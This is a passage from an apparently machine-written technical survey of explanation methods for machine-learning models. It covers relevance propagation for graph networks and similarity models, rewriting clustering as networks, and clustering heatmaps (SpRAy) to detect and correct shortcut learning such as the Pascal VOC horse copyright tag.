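The drawback is the number of walks, since each one needs its own backward pass. A fully connected graph of 20 nodes has 160,000 walks through three layers and 1.28 billion through six. Schnake and colleagues suggest scoring walks between groups of nodes first and then refining only the most relevant ones, or abandoning a walk once its relevance falls below a threshold.

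Users often want the relevance of only part of the graph, which is the sum of the relevances of all walks that stay inside that part. Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Higher-order Subgraph Attribution via Message Passing*, compute this sum in a single backward pass by adding the relevances of all the nodes in the part at each layer and dropping the rest. For the part containing B and C, the 11 at C again splits into 6 at B and 5 at C. Dropping the 1 from A leaves 5 at B, which with the 5 at C gives 10, the same as the sum of the four walks that avoid A. The computing time grows linearly with the number of layers instead of exponentially.

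Xiong and colleagues found that, in one molecule, a nitro group (one nitrogen and two oxygen atoms) and the neighbouring carbon ring together strongly supported a prediction that the molecule causes mutations. This joint effect agrees with laboratory studies, but scores for single atoms did not show it. *Relevant Walk Search for Explaining Graph Neural Networks* (2023) replaces the sums with maxima to find the most relevant individual walks without listing every walk. The search is exact for walks through single neurons and approximate for walks through whole nodes.

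### Explaining a similarity by pairs of features

A similarity model turns each of two inputs into an embedding, a list of numbers φ_1, φ_2 and so on, and multiplies the lists entry by entry:

s(x, x′) = Σ_m φ_m(x)·φ_m(x′).

Separate heatmaps for two images can't show which part of one matches which part of the other. If both images contain a wheel and a face, the heatmaps could highlight all four regions without connecting the wheels to each other.

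BiLRP, from *Building and Interpreting Deep Similarity Models* (Eberle, Büttner and colleagues, 2020), assigns relevance to pairs of features instead. It follows from ordinary LRP in two steps. LRP first explains each entry of the embedding separately. If it conserves relevance, then

φ_m(x) = Σ_i R_i^m(x),

where R_i^m is the relevance of feature i for entry m. Substituting this for both inputs turns the similarity into a sum over pairs, in which features i and i′ have the relevance

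R_ii′ = Σ_m R_i^m(x)·R_i′^m(x′).

Suppose the embedding is the hidden layer (h1, h2) of the example network. The first input, (2, 1), has the embedding (3, 1), and the second input, (3, 1), has the embedding (4, 3), so their similarity is 3·4 + 1·3 = 15. LRP-0 assigns x1 relevances of 2 for h1 and 4 for h2 in the first input, and 3 and 6 in the second. The pair (x1, x1′) therefore gets a relevance of 2·3 + 4·6 = 30.

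One way to check these numbers is to measure the joint effect of each pair: the similarity, minus the similarity without x_i, minus the similarity without x_i′, plus the similarity without both. This gives:

| Pair | BiLRP with LRP-0 | BiLRP with the z+ rule | Joint effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, x1′ | 30 | 9 | 9 |
| x1, x2′ | −10 | 2 | −1 |
| x2, x1′ | −15 | 3 | −6 |
| x2, x2′ | 10 | 1 | 10 |
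| Sum | 15 | 15 | 12 |

LRP-0 gets all the signs right but exaggerates three of the four values, because BiLRP multiplies the large, cancelling shares of one input by those of the other. The z+ rule avoids this but doesn't show which pairs lower the similarity. So the choice of rule matters at least as much for pairs as for single features.

An embedding with 512 entries needs 512 backward passes for each input. Two images of 224 by 224 pixels have about 2.5 billion pairs of pixels. Summing the relevances over patches of 16 by 16 pixels before multiplying reduces this to 38,416 pairs of patches and doesn't change the totals.

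Eberle and colleagues support BiLRP mainly with case studies. They used it to examine similarities computed with VGG-16, some of which rested on shortcuts, and to compare VGG-16 with a specialised model for a problem in the digital humanities. These cases show that the explanations can be useful, but are weaker evidence of faithfulness than the removal tests for GNN-LRP. *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), a survey, describes later applications of BiLRP to text and a related method that averages gradients over a path of inputs, as integrated gradients does, before multiplying the two sets of scores.

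### Rewriting clustering and anomaly detection as networks

Clustering algorithms sort data into groups without labels. The k-means algorithm represents each group by a centre and assigns every data point to the nearest centre. Because k-means uses distances, it has no layers of neurons through which LRP can propagate relevance. Kauffmann, Esders and colleagues (2019) solve this in *From Clustering to Cluster Explanations via Neural Networks* by rewriting the trained model as a neural network that makes the same assignments, a step they call neuralization.

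For two clusters with centres μ1 and μ2, a point x belongs to cluster 1 if it is closer to μ1. The difference between the squared distances measures how clear the assignment is:

h = ‖x − μ2‖² − ‖x − μ1‖².

When we expand the squares, the terms in x² cancel, which leaves an ordinary linear neuron:

h = w·x + b, with w = 2·(μ1 − μ2) and b = ‖μ2‖² − ‖μ1‖².

Suppose the centres are (0, 0) and (4, 2), and the point is (1, 0). The squared distances are 1 and 13, so h = 13 − 1 = 12. The neuron has weights of −8 and −4 and a bias of 20, so it also outputs −8 + 0 + 20 = 12.

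LRP-0 assigns −8 to x1, 0 to x2 and 20 to the bias. This explains little, because x1 counts as evidence against cluster 1 even though its value of 1 is closer to 0 than to 4. The scores depend on the choice of origin. The midpoint between the centres, (2, 1), where h is zero, is a more sensible reference point. Multiplying each weight by the feature's difference from the midpoint gives −8·(1 − 2) = 8 for x1 and −4·(0 − 1) = 4 for x2. Both features now support the assignment, and their relevances sum to 12.

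With more clusters, the network has one such neuron for every competing centre. *Identifying Dominant Industrial Sectors in Market States of the S&P 500* (2022) describes a second layer that takes the smallest of their values, and the point belongs to the cluster if this minimum is positive. LRP can treat the minimum like max-pooling and send all the relevance to the closest competitor. Each cluster requires a separate network to explain it.

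A similar rewriting works for a one-class support vector machine, which detects anomalies by comparing a new point with stored examples u_j of normal data. Its score for normality is

s(x) = Σ_j α_j·exp(−κ·‖x − u_j‖²),

where the α_j are learned weights and κ sets how quickly the similarity falls with distance. Taking −(1/κ)·log s(x) turns this into an anomaly score. It equals a smooth version of the minimum over the values

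d_j = ‖x − u_j‖² − (1/κ)·log α_j.

The network's first layer therefore computes distances, and its second takes a soft minimum. A squared distance is a sum over features, so it is easy to divide among them. If the point is (5, 1) and the only stored example nearby is (1, 0), the squared distance is 16 + 1, and the first feature accounts for 94% of it.

These rewritings are exact, so the explained network always agrees with the original model. The heatmap can still be unfaithful, as LRP-0's result for the two clusters shows. In several showcases, Kauffmann and colleagues use their method to assess the quality of clusters and look for new patterns in the data. A stronger test would be to change the features with the highest relevance and measure how soon the point moves to another cluster.

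## Clustering heatmaps across a dataset to find and correct shortcuts

A shortcut is a pattern across many predictions, and a heatmap explains only one. If a fifth of the images in a class have a watermark, a randomly chosen image has an 80% chance of not having it. Even a heatmap that highlights the watermark could be an isolated case. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* (2026) points out that inspecting individual heatmaps can't establish that a model consistently avoids shortcuts. One remedy is to compute heatmaps for a whole class and cluster them.

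### The horse classifier

The best-known case comes from Pascal VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs showing 20 kinds of object. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) used LRP to compare a Fisher vector classifier, an older model of the "bag of words" type, with a neural network pretrained on ImageNet.

The Fisher vector classifier and the network were almost equally good at finding horses, with average precisions of 80.45% and 81.60%. But the network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider, while many of the Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted a copyright tag in a lower corner. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and researchers had used the benchmark for years without noticing.

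In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) confirmed the shortcut by editing images. (Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language.) When they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's prediction hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "horse". Among the test images, this classifier also recognised a considerably larger share of horses with a tag than without one.

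### Spectral relevance analysis

People had found the tag by looking through heatmaps. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to automate most of this search. It has five steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of a class.
2. Shrink each heatmap to the same small size, such as 20 by 20 cells, by adding up the relevance in each cell.
3. Build a graph that links each heatmap to the few most similar ones.
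4. Estimate the number of clusters from the graph's eigenvalues.
5. Assign the heatmaps to clusters and inspect the images in each one.

For the fourth step, let w_ij be 1 if heatmaps i and j are linked and 0 otherwise. Let W be the matrix of these values, and D the diagonal matrix that holds each heatmap's number of links. The graph's Laplacian matrix is

L = D − W,

and the number of its eigenvalues that equal zero is the number of completely separate groups. Suppose that there are four heatmaps, with A linked to B and C linked to D. The eigenvalues are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so there are two groups. If a weak link of strength 0.1 also connects B to C, the eigenvalues become 0, 0.10, 2 and 2.10. Only one is now exactly zero, but the large jump after the second still indicates two groups. This jump is called an eigengap. In practice, Lapuschkin and colleagues used a normalised version of L, which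 makes classes with different numbers of images comparable.

The eigenvalues indicated four clusters in the Fisher vector classifier's horse heatmaps. One cluster highlighted horses and riders, and another highlighted hurdles and other surroundings of show jumping. The remaining two highlighted the copyright tag, one in portrait photographs and the other in landscape photographs. When the researchers clustered the photographs themselves, or the neural network's heatmaps, the largest gap came after the first eigenvalue, which indicates a single group. Clustering the images alone would therefore not have revealed the shortcut.

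SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when inspecting heatmaps of all 20 classes by hand. The network takes square images, so they had filled the space around each photograph by repeating its edge pixels. For aeroplanes, this often produced smooth blue bands, which one cluster of heatmaps highlighted. Every other way of making the images square lowered the average aeroplane score, and filling the space with random noise lowered it most. In photographs without aeroplanes, smooth sky-blue bands raised the score. The network still relied mainly on the aeroplanes themselves, so the problem was hard to detect from its accuracy.

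### Searching a thousand classes

Reading eigenvalues by hand is impractical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (Anders, Weber and colleagues, 2019) ranks the classes by how clearly their heatmaps separate into clusters. The score compares the distances between clusters with the spread inside them, averaged over several ways of dividing the heatmaps.

They tested the ranking on VGG-16 by examining the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest and 63 random ones. High scores were a good indicator of possible shortcuts, but low-scoring classes could have them too. The clusters included garbage trucks with the same watermark, cartons with Chinese characters across the image, and mannequin heads in pictures of stoles.

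A distinct cluster can also be harmless, so a person still has to decide which features belong to the task. For "swimming trunks", the two most distinct clusters contained valid pictures of trunks, and only the third showed a likely shortcut, men's bare upper bodies.

To measure what the method misses, Anders and colleagues trained ten digit classifiers, each time colouring 20% of the training images of a different digit. The heatmaps separated clearly for six of the ten digits. For five of those six, the classifier's accuracy fell below 30% when every test image had the colour, so it had learned the shortcut. But the classifier trained with some coloured 8s also tended to label coloured digits "8", and its heatmaps did not reveal this.

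Looking for unusual activations works less well than clustering heatmaps. Anders and colleagues placed a small grey patch on a quarter of the aeroplane images in CIFAR-10 and applied a method designed to detect planted triggers, which identified the altered images hardly better than chance. When they put the patch on images of other objects and relabelled those as aeroplanes, the same method detected them perfectly. A natural shortcut is harder to find because the affected images also contain real evidence for their class.

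### Correcting the model

The simplest correction is to delete the affected images and retrain, but this also discards any useful information they contain. Anders and colleagues propose two alternatives, both of which can use the direction in which an artefact changes a layer's activations. They estimate this direction by training a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with the artefact from those of images without it. The direction v is the classifier's weight vector, scaled to length 1.

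The first method, augmentation, adds the artefact to training images of all classes and continues training, so that the artefact no longer predicts any one class. It can add either the artefact's pixels to the image or the direction v to the activations. The second method, projection, needs no further training of the network. It replaces the activations a with

h(a) = a − v·(vᵀa − vᵀz),

where z is the average activation of images without the artefact. For example, if v is (1, 0) and z is (2, 3), activations of (7, 4) become (2, 4). The first number returns to its usual value and the second stays the same.

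On the coloured digits, all classifiers were about 99% accurate on ordinary test images, but some fell to 10% when every image had the colour. After augmentation, accuracy on the coloured images was also close to 99%. On 100 ImageNet classes, adding a jigsaw pattern to every test image made an ordinary model's accuracy collapse, while the augmented model was still about 50% accurate. Adding the garbage-truck watermark barely affected either model, even though its cluster had been one of the clearest. High relevance on an artefact therefore doesn't guarantee that adding it to other images will change many predictions.

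For projection, Anders and colleagues mostly report changes in class scores. They tested three VGG-16 models:

- an ImageNet classifier that associated mannequin heads with stoles
- a classifier of skin lesions (ISIC 2019) that associated coloured band-aids with harmless moles
- a classifier of faces by gender (Adience) that associated shirt collars with men

The table gives average scores on ordinary images before any change, after adding the direction v to their activations, and after then applying the projection. The ImageNet scores are rescaled logits, and the others are probabilities.

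| Dataset and class | Ordinary | Artefact added | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, true class | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.87 |
| ImageNet, "stole" | 0.11 | 0.53 | 0.11 |
| ISIC 2019, true class | 0.97 | 0.30 | 0.96 |
| ISIC 2019, harmless mole | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.52 |
| Adience, "female" | 0.49 | 0.06 | 0.60 |
| Adience, "male" | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.40 |

The scores recover partly because the projection removes the same direction that the test adds, so they would recover even if v described the wrong feature. Anders and colleagues therefore applied LRP to the linear classifier that defines v. In the skin-lesion model, at the layer used for the table, v responded partly to the lesion, yet the scores recovered almost perfectly. In a deeper layer, v matched the band-aids much more closely, and the projection shifted relevance from the band-aids to the lesion.

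The right layer for removing an artefact depends on the artefact. Simple artefacts in a fixed position, such as a border, were easiest to remove near the input, while mannequin heads, which vary in position and appearance, were easier to remove in deeper layers.

Removing one shortcut can leave others in place, so a model may need several rounds of detection and correction. Projection suits this better than augmentation because it takes little computation per round. In explanatory interactive learning, a person inspects explanations during training and adds copies of the affected images with noise covering the artefact. Other methods penalise relevance in unwanted regions, but Anders and colleagues warn that this may change the heatmap without changing what the model relies on.

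### When the correction removes useful signal

With the face classifier, an imprecise direction caused the projection to remove more than the test had added. After correction, the average probability of "female" was 0.60 instead of the original 0.49. Anders and colleagues had estimated v only from photographs of men, because few women in the dataset wore shirt collars. Many of the men with collars also had visible ears, and the correction suppressed both features. In photographs of women, the classifier that defines v sometimes classified long hair as a collar.

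The correction lowered the model's overall accuracy. For women, it fixed 3.1% of the wrong predictions but made 0.9% of the correct ones wrong. The model was already 94% accurate, so in 1,000 photographs of women with 60 errors, the correction would fix about 2 predictions and make about 8 wrong. For men, it fixed 8.4% of the wrong predictions and made 0.4% of the correct ones wrong.

If the test images also contain the shortcut, a model that stops using it should score lower on them, so a fall in accuracy doesn't always mean that the correction failed. Separating this effect from a loss of useful signal requires test images in which the shortcut no longer predicts the class.

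### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

Finding a known watermark in a heatmap is easier than discovering an unknown one. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained classifiers of hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog breeds to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then tested the gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and Guided Backpropagation.

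When the images contained the tag, the heatmaps of models that relied on it usually highlighted it, but so did many heatmaps of models that ignored it. For hand X-rays, the average similarity to an ideal heatmap, with all its relevance on the tag, was 0.65 to 0.81 for models that used the tag and 0.46 to 0.61 for models that didn't. When the images contained no tag, the heatmaps didn't reveal that the model had learned to use one.

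Two hundred people rated, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a model. Without explanations, the median rating for a model with a shortcut was 4. With SmoothGrad heatmaps it was 3, whether or not participants knew about possible shortcuts. The only group that clearly rejected the faulty model, with a median of 2, knew what to look for and used a method that measures a model's response to a concept chosen in advance.

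*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more optimistically that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. Clustering also answers part of the objection, because the user doesn't need to suspect a particular artefact and the analysis covers the images that contain it, as the aeroplane padding shows. Adebayo and colleagues did not test LRP or clustering, but two of their concerns still apply: someone must recognise the shortcut in a cluster, and tagged images could form a cluster even if the model ignores the tag. The method must therefore include adding and removing the artefact to check whether the model uses it.

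The artefact must also be in the images the user analyses. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a classifier learned to recognise sheep by a red square found only in the training images. It then often mistook sheep without the square for cows. Heatmaps of the test images can't highlight a square that isn't there, so the paper traces predictions back to regions of the training images. Running SpRAy on the training set could also reveal the square.

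### Artefacts without a location, and rules that ignore the class

A shrunken heatmap records where the relevance is, so it suits artefacts that stay in one place. A blurred background has no fixed position, and Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps were poor at revealing it even when the user knew about it. Colour can also be lost, because people usually add up the relevance of a pixel's red, green and blue values before displaying a heatmap. Anders and colleagues kept the three values separate for the coloured digits.

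One can also cluster relevance inside the network. In the swimming-trunks example, the clusters separated best in a middle layer, where neurons can respond to a body wherever it appears in the image. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations* describes SpRAy with either LRP or concept relevance propagation, which assigns relevance to individual filters. In the paper's example, half of the training images of the digit 0 are red, and the heatmaps form two clusters, one for colour and one for shape.

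The propagation rule also matters. Lapuschkin and colleagues explained their neural network with α = 2 and β = 1 in every layer. Sixt and colleagues later found that heatmaps made with this setting are largely insensitive to the class being explained. Clusters of such heatmaps can show that some images share a feature that the lower layers detect strongly, but not that the explained class depends on it. For the aeroplanes, changing the padding provided the evidence of that dependence. Anders and colleagues used a composite of LRP-ε, LRP-γ and the box rule, which restores some dependence on the class.

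### Medical images and unsupervised models

Medical classifiers have learned many shortcuts, including chest drains, skin markings and the hospital where an X-ray was taken. Some shortcuts are invisible to people. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) describes classifiers that detected Alzheimer's disease in brain scans partly from cues to the patient's sex and race. Comparing heatmaps for the disease with heatmaps for sex and race revealed this. The method works even when no one can see the cue, but the user must already suspect which attribute matters. *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (2026) adds that pooling such comparisons over a dataset can hide shortcuts that vary in position or affect only some images.

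*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses AI agents for part of the inspection. A sparse autoencoder extracts features from chest X-rays, and an agent then scores each feature from 0 (real evidence of a collapsed lung) to 10 (a clear shortcut). The instructions list likely shortcuts such as tubes, text and image borders, so the agents have more guidance than a person searching for an unknown fault.

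Models trained without labels can learn shortcuts too. *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) compared heatmaps with pixel-level annotations of the true anomalies. Every model tested sometimes relied on the wrong features, each in a different way. Combining the models reduced the problem and improved detection.

Kauffmann and colleagues, who had rewritten clustering algorithms as neural networks, later looked for shortcuts in unsupervised learning more generally. *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning* (2024), the preprint of their 2025 report, uses explanations built on LRP and finds that shortcuts are widespread. Many other systems build on unsupervised models, so a shortcut in one model can affect every system built on it.

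The same concern applies to foundation models, large models that users adapt to many tasks. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) cautions that a model's activations may reveal which scanner took an image even if its predictions don't depend on the scanner. Changing the cue, or comparing images of the same tissue from different scanners, gives stronger evidence of dependence. The paper also warns that forcing a model to ignore differences between scanners can also suppress medically meaningful differences.
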